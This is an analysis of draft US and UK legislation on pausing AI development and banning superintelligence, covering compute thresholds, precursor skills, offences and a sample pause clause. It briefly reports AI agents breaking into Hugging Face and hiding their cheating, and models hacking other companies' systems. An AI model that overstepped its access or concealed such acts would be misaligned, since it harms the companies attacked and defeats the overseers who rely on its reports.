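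Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's parameters to favour the successful attempts. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP this way, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25. The model would then cross the threshold only if "trained" includes this later work. SB 53 counts it, and any draft with a compute threshold should be as clear about whether it does.

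The computation a model does while answering is harder to count than its training compute. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the developer lets the model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100, it does a thousand times as much computation per answer and can often solve harder problems, but its training compute doesn't change. Distillation can also make a model more capable than its training compute suggests, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers without the large one's compute counting toward its total.

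As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold with fairly ordinary products. Over time, the threshold can become too loose for the best developers and too strict for everyone else.

Legislators can let someone update the compute threshold. S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to write a new definition by rule, but Congress has to approve it. Requiring approval stops an official from quietly exempting a favoured company or extending the law to every chatbot, though a deadlocked Congress could leave an obsolete threshold in place for years. A drafter could instead use compute only to decide which models a regulator must examine, and base the decision to stop a model on tests of what it can do. A badly set threshold would then do less damage, because a harmless model above it would face an inspection instead of a ban. A dangerous model below it would still go unexamined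 unless the regulator could also select models for other reasons.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses "superintelligence" for AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". A definition this loose can work in scholarship, but a criminal court would need to know what counts as "generally".

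The American sponsors started from a similar idea. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, gave two alternative tests. Under the first, a system would count if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could easily be modified to do so. Under the second, it would count if it could plan and carry out humanity's "disempowerment", for instance by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

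The sponsors seem to have tightened the performance test before introducing the bill. Stan describes it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also describes AI that "exceeds" human cognition. Under these descriptions, a system that only equals people, which is closer to what most researchers call artificial general intelligence, would fall outside the test. A court would also need a list of domains to decide what counts as "most", and there is no agreed list.

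The hardest word to interpret is "human". Leading models already outperform the average adult at many written tasks, such as programming, translation and mathematics. If "human" means an average adult, the bill may therefore define some existing models as superintelligent, whereas probably none qualifies yet if it means the best specialist in each field. The drafter could specify which meaning applies in a few words.

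The phrase "easily be modified", from the sponsors' summary, addresses a loophole. Without similar wording, a company could train a very powerful system, add a filter that makes it refuse difficult questions, and argue that the system does not exhibit superhuman abilities. But the phrase would also require a court to judge a system that the company never made, and "easily" could mean an afternoon's work for an expert or for anyone with a laptop.

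The national security test in clause 3 of ControlAI's draft is whether a system could do serious damage because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" four authorities as they carry out their functions: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft doesn't mention human performance.

The same system can count as superintelligent under one text but not the other. A system that excels at mathematics and science but has no skill at evading the police could be superintelligent under the American performance test but not under clause 3. A narrow hacking program that could shut down military communications would fail the American test but might well meet the British definition. Most people would not call such a program superintelligent, though they might still want to ban it.

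The five British verbs also differ greatly in strength. Ordinary criminals circumvent the police every day, but neutralising the army would be an extraordinary feat. The draft excludes small cases mainly by requiring serious damage to national security. It is unclear whether a system has to defeat all four authorities or only one. The draft joins them with "and", but a court would probably read this as a list of the bodies that count, so getting round any one of them could be enough.

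The American disempowerment test is closer to clause 3 but much harder to meet, since a system could wreck one country's security without disempowering humanity. The sponsors' summary then made the test easier to meet by using the word "undermining", which might cover a successful propaganda campaign against a government.

It is hard to prove that a system meets either harm test, because prosecutors can't release it to find out whether it can defeat the police. They would need simulations and expert witnesses, and in Britain the best evidence might be a classified account of the state's own weaknesses.

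### Resources, skills and accelerants

By the time a system clearly meets any definition of superintelligence, enforcement may be impossible, so both texts also restrict precursors. S. 5493 defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason. The British draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently. Roll Call and Reason together describe five of the six American characteristics, which overlap considerably with the British lists.

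| Subject | S. 5493 | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Capacity to automate or greatly accelerate it | An accelerant: the objective of enabling AI to do a substantial part of it with "material autonomy" |
| Hacking | Getting round restrictions to break into computers | A skill: independently gaining unauthorised access |
| Weapons | Providing "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A skill: independently designing, making, modifying or procuring high-risk technology |
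| Deception | Deceiving humans | A skill: independently persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful actions |
| Self-modification | Changing its own functions | No separate category, though automated research partly covers it |
| Computing power | A separate 10^25 line for the pause | A resource: capacity to run AI workloads, which suppliers must track |

The British draft also lists the capability to acquire money or credit independently. This is worth watching, since an AI with money could hire people and rent computers. But the draft only requires enough to buy "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", so the definition could cover an agent that runs a small online shop.

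Clause 4 of the draft defines compute as the capacity of AI chips, and clause 12 makes designated suppliers keep a register of who gets that capacity, how much they get and, where known, what it is for. The draft sets no FLOP threshold, which avoids a number that would go out of date, but a register by itself doesn't stop anyone from training a model.

The word "independently" significantly limits the British skills. Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot precise questions and uses the answers to design a dangerous virus. This could easily count as uplift under the American bill, but probably not under the British clause 5, because the biologist is directing the work. If the chatbot planned each step and an amateur only carried out its instructions, the British definition would apply, because it disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" or limited to doing what the system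 directs.

A definition based only on the capacity to deceive humans would also cover nearly every chatbot, since almost any of them can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one. The British draft instead requires the capability to induce actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, and it excludes speech and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Its definition of high-risk technology is looser. The examples include "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, so an AI that designs an ordinary delivery van might qualify.

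The texts also differ in the legal effect of a precursor. Under S. 5493, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one listed trait. The British draft mainly targets improvement. It treats work designed to make a system materially better at a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. Under it, a company could keep a model that is already good at hacking, but could face serious legal consequences for training a better one.

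"Material improvement" is one of the most important phrases in the British draft. Under clause 13, an improvement is material if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it a meaningful increase, and ministers can set test scores as evidence. But this explanation applies only "for the purposes of this section", and the main offence is in clause 7, so a court trying someone for that offence would have no binding definition of the phrase. A drafter could fix this by moving the explanation to clause 5.

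Clause 6 also has drafting errors. The explanation of when an AI acts with "material autonomy" is in subsection (3) and refers to itself, when it should refer to subsection (2), where the phrase appears. The paragraph requiring ministers to specify automated research was probably once a separate subsection, because making it one again would correct all the later cross-references. One of these errors could matter in practice. The draft seems to intend that Parliament must vote on each new accelerant, but its literal wording would let a minister add one, and so create a serious crime, through a procedure in which the rule stands unless Parliament objects.

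The British precursors would not exist in law until a minister specified them in regulations. Under the draft, the minister "must" specify compute, four skills and automated AI research, but there is no deadline, so a government that disliked the act could stall for some time. The American list would apply without further regulations, but its wording would be fixed in the statute.

### Applying the texts to AI in 2026

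S. 5493 would almost certainly outlaw the leading models of 2026. When its sponsors announced the bill, they said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason points out that the bill lists both traits. It also lists deceiving humans, and the Hugging Face break-in looks very much like an example, since Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their cheating.

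The British answer is less certain. The agents broke into a company, but that falls far short of showing that they could seriously damage national security by getting round the authorities. The June dispute over Fable 5 suggests how such a trial might go. A prosecutor would have at least the start of a case under clause 3 if David Sacks was right that the jailbreak produced a working cyber weapon, but no case if Anthropic was right that it exposed only minor flaws. Whoever was right, the company could probably keep using the model unless a court accepted the prosecutor's view, but a successor with better hacking skills would raise the question of material improvement.

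Automated research is the most revealing test of a draft's definition because it is already routine. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People supervised the work that Claude led.

Under the American wording, the test is whether Claude has the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Anthropic's lawyers could argue that 26% under supervision is not automation of "the process", since that phrase suggests the whole of it. They would still have to deal with the words "greatly accelerate". METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's role in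 research. Schlangen accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great", but thinks "automate" covers current models anyway. That reading is plausible, since people call it automation even when a factory automates only part of a process.

Whether the British wording covers a project depends on how people supervise it. If Anthropic did this research in the UK, Claude would be acting with material autonomy when it determined or materially influenced the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person had specified or approved them before each material stage. Work that Claude "led" probably meets the first condition. The project would be legal if a researcher approved the plan at every stage, but not if they only checked the results afterwards.

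This is a better line than the American one because a laboratory can follow it without giving up AI assistance. But it is easy to evade, because Clause 6 doesn't require the approval to be informed. A researcher could sign off a hundred plans without reading them. The drafters could close that gap by repeating the draft's language for precursor skills, which disregards "nominal or perfunctory" involvement.

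The definition of deployment matters for the same reason. Much of this research happens inside the company, often with unreleased models. S. 5493 expressly covers internal deployment. According to the copy on Congress.wiki, S. 2938 defines "deploy" as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Its rules on deployment would therefore not apply to a model that a company used only for its own research.

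### Does the American wording go too far?

Schlangen's main criticism in Reason is that S. 5493 bans systems for what they could do, whether or not they have done any harm. He argues that, by the sponsors' own description, the ban would make today's frontier AI illegal. He adds that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and does not define it.

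Supporters of the bill had already replied to the more general complaint that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is. Resistbot's September petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the point that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation. It adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The comparison to other laws is fair, since juries decide whether a surgeon was negligent after hearing from other surgeons, and regulators decide whether a drug is safe enough to sell.

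But this reply works much better for "superintelligence" than for the precursors. Expert judgment helps when it is unclear which side of the boundary a system falls on. Schlangen objects that current models clearly fall on the forbidden side, and hearing more experts on whether these models can hack computers or speed up research would give a court more reason to agree.

The sponsors could accept the charge and say they do want to outlaw these models, because the traits are already dangerous. That would fit their statements about hacking and automated research. It would fit less well with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would also sit awkwardly with his enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs, since the models that help scientists most often have the listed traits. If the sponsors want to spare existing models, they could exempt those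 released before a set date, or require a measured level of each trait instead of its presence alone.

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract Republicans. It would avoid the arguments over deception and weapons, but its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, the one term that S. 5493 left undefined. They would also have to decide whether a laboratory where AI leads a quarter of the research already meets that definition.

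## How is a temporary pause written?

In a podcast interview that Reason links to, Casar said his narrower bill would restrain recursive self-improvement "until we have better control on the situation". That makes the bill a pause, at least in intention. His wording also shows the main difficulty in writing a pause, because a court would need to know who decides that "we" have better control, and on what evidence.

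### What the activists asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023. The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", according to the extract in the U.S. Senate data centre bill. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. None of the leading laboratories paused, and no government imposed one.

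A lawyer would struggle to enforce almost every phrase in the letter. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a competitor planning a new model could not tell in advance whether it would be "more powerful". It could find out only by testing the finished model, which would be too late. The letter named nobody to verify the pause or to decide which actors were "key", and "at least 6 months" set no maximum length.

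The signatories also urged laboratories to spend the pause agreeing on safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the end of the pause did not depend on those protocols, so a laboratory could have waited six months and resumed work without agreeing to anything. The signatories were clearer about what could continue, writing that they did not want to halt AI development in general.

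In April 2023 the institute published "Policymaking in the Pause", a paper on what governments should do during the pause. It recommended outside audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against leaked models, more money for safety research and standards for AI-generated content. It contained no clause for the pause itself. The recommendations would also have taken far longer than six months to put in place. The EU's AI Act, which covers only some of them, entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

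PauseAI, a protest group that began in 2023, came closer to legal language. Its proposal would allow the training of general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed, and an international agency would oversee the rule. In one version, "more powerful" meant more than a trillion parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. An inspector could check the parameter count and the training compute. But read literally, the requirement that safety be "guaranteed" could never be met, so the pause would be permanent. Regulators of aircraft and drugs decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without guaranteeing safety. A drafter could similarly require a named body to find that the risk is below a stated level, though nobody can yet measure that risk with much confidence.

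The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was shorter. According to the same U.S. Senate bill, its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Because it has conditions for ending, it is closer to a pause, though the conditions are very demanding and supporters often call it a ban. The statement gives no procedure for deciding whether either condition has been met. A drafter could turn the first into a vote of an expert panel, say nine members out of twelve, and the second into a vote in Congress, but people would then argue about who appoints the panel.

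### Seven questions for two bills

The gaps in these texts suggest seven questions that a pause clause should answer. The table applies them to two bills from Sanders: S. 4214, the data centre moratorium of March 2026, and S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September. The answers for S. 5493 come from Stan, Roll Call and the summary by Sanders and Casar.

| Question | S. 4214 | S. 5493 |
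|---|---|---|
| Who must obey? | The bill names nobody | Any person or entity |
| What stops? | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more |
| What may continue? | Training and use of AI in existing data centres | Work below that line, unless the permanent ban covers it |
| When does it start? | On enactment, even for half-built sites | At once |
| Who checks? | The Secretary of Energy | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
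| What ends it? | A law that meets a list of conditions and expressly ends the moratorium | The department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| What if that never happens? | The halt continues | The halt apparently continues |

### The data centre moratorium

Under S. 4214, all the buildings, equipment and other stationary items on one site, or on connected sites under common ownership or control, count as an AI data centre if they are used to develop or run AI models "at scale". They also count if they have more than 20 megawatts of capacity and either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack.

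The common ownership rule stops a company from splitting a 60-megawatt campus into four smaller sites to avoid the physical test. But that test doesn't depend on what the computers do, so it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather. It also misses some sites that matter, such as the 10,000-chip data centre that could reach 10^25 operations in about a month. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including a share of the cooling, that site needs only 15 megawatts. The government would then have to persuade a court that the site works "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The use test would be even harder to apply to a site under construction, because the site is not yet in use.

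The moratorium provides that construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would have to stop. It doesn't specify whether the owner, the builder or the AI company that will rent the computers would be breaking the law if work continued. It also doesn't define "upgrading", so a company that replaced broken chips with newer ones could not be sure it was acting legally.

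Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. But a laboratory could start its largest training run ever the day after enactment if it used existing data centres. The bill would slow development later, as demand for computing power outgrew supply. The quarterly reports it requires from the Secretary of Energy must cover water, energy, noise, wages and cooling chemicals at each site, but not which models are trained there.

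To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that ensure several things:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- policies prevent job losses from AI, and AI companies share their wealth with the public;
- new data centres don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies;
- new data centres create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

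Only the first condition deals with the dangers of AI models, and it starts at release, after training is over. The breadth of the conditions is politically useful because data centres worry many people who have never thought about superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Axios notes that Sanders has found common cause with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, in opposing data centres. But a legislator who wants only a safety pause has to defend the labour conditions too.

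The list of conditions has limited legal weight, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws. A single sentence could end the moratorium even if none of the conditions had been met. The default matters more. If Congress does nothing, building stays illegal, and a president who liked the moratorium could veto a repeal. The temporary halt could easily become a permanent ban, even though nobody had voted for one.

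The export rule is the sponsors' answer to the complaint that construction would move abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, and of products that contain them, for use in AI data centres or large-scale AI training in any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands from Congress. The rule would also cover re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It would take effect on enactment, before the United States had such laws. Probably no country would have all the comparable laws by then, so the rule would begin as a nearly worldwide embargo on American AI hardware.

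That would put great pressure on other governments, but it would also give foreign chipmakers a reason to replace American suppliers. The penalties would also be uneven. If the Commerce Department enforced the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, someone who deliberately shipped chips illegally could face up to 20 years in prison, while S. 4214 sets no penalty for building an illegal data centre in the United States.

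### The pause in S. 5493

Six months later, Sanders and Casar proposed a second bill that targets AI development directly. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence and its precursors with a temporary pause on advanced AI. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department, Stan reports. The department's rules would require companies to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it to the public, according to Roll Call.

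The pause would start before the department meant to enforce it existed. Prosecutors could presumably bring charges in the meantime, but they would have no specialist inspectors to find out what was running in a data centre. The drafters could fix this by giving an existing department the job until the new one opened.

The ending condition is also hard to apply. "Fully staffed" could mean that the department has a secretary, that it has filled most of its posts or that it has no vacancies at all, which is rare in any large organisation. New agencies can take years to get a confirmed leader. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate didn't confirm its first director until July 2013. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them quickly and issuing very weak rules, if a court accepted those rules as "clear".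 S. 4214 leaves the decision to Congress, whereas S. 5493 leaves much of it to the executive.

The end of the pause would change little for many models, because the ban on precursors is permanent. A model that can hack into computers would still be illegal after the department had finished its rules. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which could make such a model legal. But removing a skill usually takes further training, which is hard to distinguish from the development that the pause forbids. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which presumably means deleting the weights. That would work only if officials could find every copy.

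Of the two Sanders bills, S. 4214 would stop new data centres but let training continue. S. 5493 would stop the training of advanced models, but its pause doesn't cover construction. A laboratory that doubled its stock of chips during a training pause could afterwards finish a run twice as large in the same time, so models' abilities might jump suddenly when training resumed.

#### Who could go to prison?

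An individual who violated the pause or the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Reason* objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Suppose engineers warn a manager that a new model may be able to break into computers. The manager cancels the tests and gives the model to the whole company. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that the manager knew the model could do this, but could probably prove recklessness. If the bill punished only intentional violations, executives would have a good reason not to find out what their models can do.

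Recklessness could also cover honest disagreements. Researchers often can't predict which skills a model will acquire, and a jury that knows a model turned out to be dangerous may decide too readily that the warning signs were obvious. Because twenty years is a long sentence for a bad forecast, the drafters could reserve prison for people who knew they were breaking the law and fine the reckless ones. They could also protect anyone who ran the department's required tests and reported the results.

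The sponsors promise "the corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means that a government dissolves a company or takes away its right to do business. American companies normally get their charters from a state, so a federal charter would give the department something to revoke. But no company would have a federal charter during the pause, and the sponsors don't explain in their summary how the penalty would work in that period.

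### The dispute over S. 5493

The sponsors argue that AI companies have lost control of their models and broken their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, lists incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked into other companies' systems, and adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one of them. It also quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling" of new models if they outpaced its safeguards.

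Those quotations show that the companies accept the principle of a pause, but not that they accept this one. Each promise depended on the company's own judgment that its safeguards had failed, whereas S. 5493 would stop everyone above the compute threshold, including a developer whose safeguards worked. The sponsors could answer that a company under pressure to beat its rivals is the wrong judge of its own safeguards. Several employees of AI companies agree with them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti.

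Opponents' main argument is that China would continue while the United States stopped. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

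Sanders did address China, comparing the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the new department to seek agreements with other countries. The comparison supports a treaty better than it supports this pause, because Reagan did not stop building weapons before he negotiated. Supporters could make more use of another remark in Trump's speech, that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, the country would keep its lead through a pause of a few months, but might lose it if the pause lasted until a new department was fully staffed.

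Some groups that share the sponsors' worries did not fully support the bill either. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

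Casar's idea of a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement partly responds to those odds. It would leave other large-scale training legal, so fewer businesses would have a reason to oppose it. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed back to S. 5493. The bill helps with penalties and enforcement, but "better control" would still need a test and someone to apply it.

### An illustrative pause clause

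A drafter might begin with a campaigner's demand: "No person may train a frontier model." In US federal law, "person" normally includes companies, but courts usually presume that it excludes the government, so a military laboratory could keep training models. Courts also presume that American statutes apply only inside the country, so a company could move its training abroad. Adding federal agencies, American companies and their foreign subsidiaries to the sentence deals with both problems.

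The definition of "frontier model" needs a compute threshold, which this example sets at 10^26 FLOP. The clause has to count training done after the main run and forbid further training of models already above the threshold, because otherwise companies could keep improving their existing models.

The rule against additions would prevent a developer from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw. An exception for safety fixes helps, but companies would be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as fixes. A cap on the computing used for fixes limits this abuse. If a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a 1% cap would allow 3 × 10^24 FLOP for all its fixes together. The clause should also state that people may keep using existing models, since hospitals and software companies couldn't replace them overnight.

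The start date matters more than in most laws because developers could use a notice period to complete a large training run. A laboratory with 100,000 chips of the kind in the data centre example could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so 30 days' notice would allow a run as large as the threshold. It is safer for the pause to start on enactment, since a developer can save a model's state and stop training quickly.

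An existing department should check compliance so that inspections can begin at once. The clause also needs a penalty. A civil fine for knowing or reckless violations would avoid imprisoning researchers for misjudgments, although a very rich company might pay it and continue the violation.

The hardest choice is how the pause ends. If the clause says "when clear rules are in place", people can argue about what counts as clear, so it should name an event with a date, such as the day particular rules take effect. It should also state what those rules must require. Otherwise, an official could end the pause by issuing a single page of advice.

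The rules may never come, and whether the pause has an expiry date determines who benefits from the delay. If the pause expires after two years regardless, companies can gain by fighting the rules in court until then. Without an expiry date, officials who prefer a permanent halt can gain by never finishing the rules. The clause below is meant to create a temporary pause, so it expires and leaves any extension to Congress. Campaigners who think an unsafe restart would be worse than a permanent halt would delete the date and accept that their pause might become a ban.

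**Illustrative clause (not from any bill)**

> (a) From the date of enactment, no person in the United States, American company, foreign subsidiary of an American company, or federal agency may train an AI model if doing so would bring the total computation used to train it, including after its initial training, above 10^26 operations, or would add to a total already above that limit. (b) Subsection (a) does not restrict the use of existing models. It also does not apply to training that only corrects a safety or security flaw, if the developer notifies the Secretary of Commerce first and all such training together uses no more than 1% of the computation used to train the model before enactment. (c) The Secretary may inspect any data centre in the United States that is capable of training a model above the limit in subsection (a), including its chips and the records of their use. (d) A company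 that knowingly or recklessly violates subsection (a) is liable to a civil penalty of up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue. (e) This section expires two years after enactment or on the day when federal rules requiring independent safety tests of models above that limit before release take effect, whichever comes first. Congress may extend it by law.

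## How is a ban on superintelligence written?

A ban has no end date, unlike the pause clause above, which expires after two years unless Congress extends it. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted with the lawyer Daniel Greenberg, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK until Parliament repealed the law.

Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill, outlined the idea in December 2025 in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He wanted the government's promised AI bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence and give a role to the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models. The government produced no such bill, and ControlAI had a full draft by May 2026. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) records its publication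 on 7 September. Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak briefly in favour of a new law (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The clause numbers below are from the May draft.

### The offences

Clause 7 makes it an offence to intentionally or recklessly develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. Without further explanation, the intentional offence would catch almost nobody. A system counts as superintelligent under the draft only if it could seriously damage national security by getting round the authorities, and a company's managers would say they meant to build a very capable assistant that obeys the law.

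The drafters deal with this by listing activities that count as facilitating superintelligence. These include work designed to make a model materially better at a precursor skill, such as hacking, and work on a precursor accelerant, which at first would mean automated AI research. A prosecutor who can prove that a company set out to build a better hacking model doesn't have to prove that the company wanted superintelligence.

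Clause 7 also rules out three defences to the intentional offence. A company could not plead that it hoped to cure cancer, that it had followed a voluntary safety policy, or that the work was secondary to other research. The frontier developers have all published safety policies, so they would probably try the second defence first if it were allowed.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
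|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence or facilitating it (clause 7) | Intention or recklessness | Life in prison; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence (clause 9) | Intention | The same |
| Work on a precursor accelerant (clause 14) | Intention | The same |
| Ignoring the required precautions (clause 13) | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine set by the minister |
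| Concealing information about chips or precautions (clause 19) | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Disobeying a notice, direction or inspector (clause 30) | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

### Recklessness

Recklessness under the draft requires a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence. The person must also have failed to give that risk "due consideration", or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

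This is harsher than the usual English rule. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed their convictions because they had not realised that the fire could spread to the building. Since then, English courts have generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The draft moves back towards the older rule, under which failing to think about an obvious risk was enough. But it takes account of what the defendant knew, so a student would not have to meet the standard of a chief scientist.

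The stricter rule would stop a company from escaping liability by cancelling its tests, but life imprisonment is a very severe maximum for failing to think about the risk. English law allows a life sentence for manslaughter by gross negligence, but only after somebody has died. Clause 7 would allow one even if nobody had been harmed and no superintelligence existed. The drafters could reserve the heaviest sentence for people who knew about the risk, as in the American bill.

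The prosecution would still have trouble proving that the risk was substantial, since nobody can calculate the probability that one training run will lead to superintelligence. Clause 8 avoids this problem by presuming substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill, which experts can test. However, the presumption treats every much better hacking model as a step towards superintelligence, which may be untrue of a narrow program that can only hack.

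The draft doesn't make clear whether a defendant may disprove the presumption of substantial risk. Under the next subsection, ignoring the required precautions is enough to establish a company's recklessness "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption of substantial risk has no such wording. A court would probably let the defendant try to disprove it anyway, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, but repeating the phrase would settle the point.

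A company accused of recklessness can point to extra precautions it took, but the court must disregard any that were meant to manage a superintelligence instead of preventing one. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would count in the company's favour, but building a more secure bunker for the finished system would not. The rule follows from the sponsors' belief that nobody could control such a system, so it will seem unreasonable to anyone who thinks containment might work.

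### Watching the chips and prescribing precautions

The Home Secretary could designate companies that supply computing power, starting with those that have a significant share of the national supply. "Provider" includes anyone who controls the chips, so a laboratory that owns its data centre could also be designated. Besides the customer register, designated companies would regularly report their total capacity and which customers used more than a set share of it.

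Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using its chips to break the law. Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, and many report too much because staying silent is riskier. A chip supplier would have even less evidence, since it can see that thousands of chips are busy but often can't see what they are training. The Home Secretary would have to publish guidance on warning signs. A supplier that broke these rules would face a civil penalty, but the draft sets no maximum, doesn't specify who would impose it and provides no appeal.

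Regulations would set out the precautions for developers. They must require developers to filter training data and ensure that training doesn't reward precursor skills. They must also address harmless skills that could carry over into dangerous ones. This last requirement could be very demanding, because programming and hacking rely on much of the same knowledge. A strict minister could use it to limit how good a coding assistant may become.

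Before making these regulations, the minister must give Parliament a "precautionary assessment". It has to explain:

- how AI development could produce a material improvement in a precursor skill;
- how each precaution would reduce that risk;
- why the precautions together give reasonable assurance;
- why they restrict no more than they need to.

The minister must review the assessment at least every six months. This is one of the better parts of the draft because it forces the government to give reasons in both directions, and a company could ask a court to strike down a precaution that had no reasoning behind it. But the regulations would stand without a vote unless Parliament objected. The assessment could also become an excuse for delay. A minister who honestly concluded that no known precautions were adequate could not complete it, and so could not lawfully require any precautions.

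### One laboratory, clause by clause

Suppose the Home Secretary has made all the regulations, and a London laboratory with an annual turnover of £500 million wants to build a better programming assistant. It legally rents 10,000 chips, and the supplier records the purpose.

The regulations require the laboratory to remove hacking tutorials from its training data. This would take a month, so a manager skips it. The laboratory commits its first offence when it trains the model on the unfiltered data. The prosecution would only have to show that the laboratory ignored the rule without a reasonable excuse, not that the model became more dangerous.

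After training, the model can break into 45 out of 100 practice networks, up from 12 for its predecessor. Most experts would call that a meaningful increase. The laboratory wanted a better programmer, so intention would be hard to prove, but recklessness would not. The improvement triggers the presumption of substantial risk, and the missing filter establishes the rest unless the laboratory has evidence to the contrary. Its managers could face life in prison over a model that is probably far from superintelligent. Cancelling the launch would not help, because the laboratory had already committed the offence during training, before the test revealed it.

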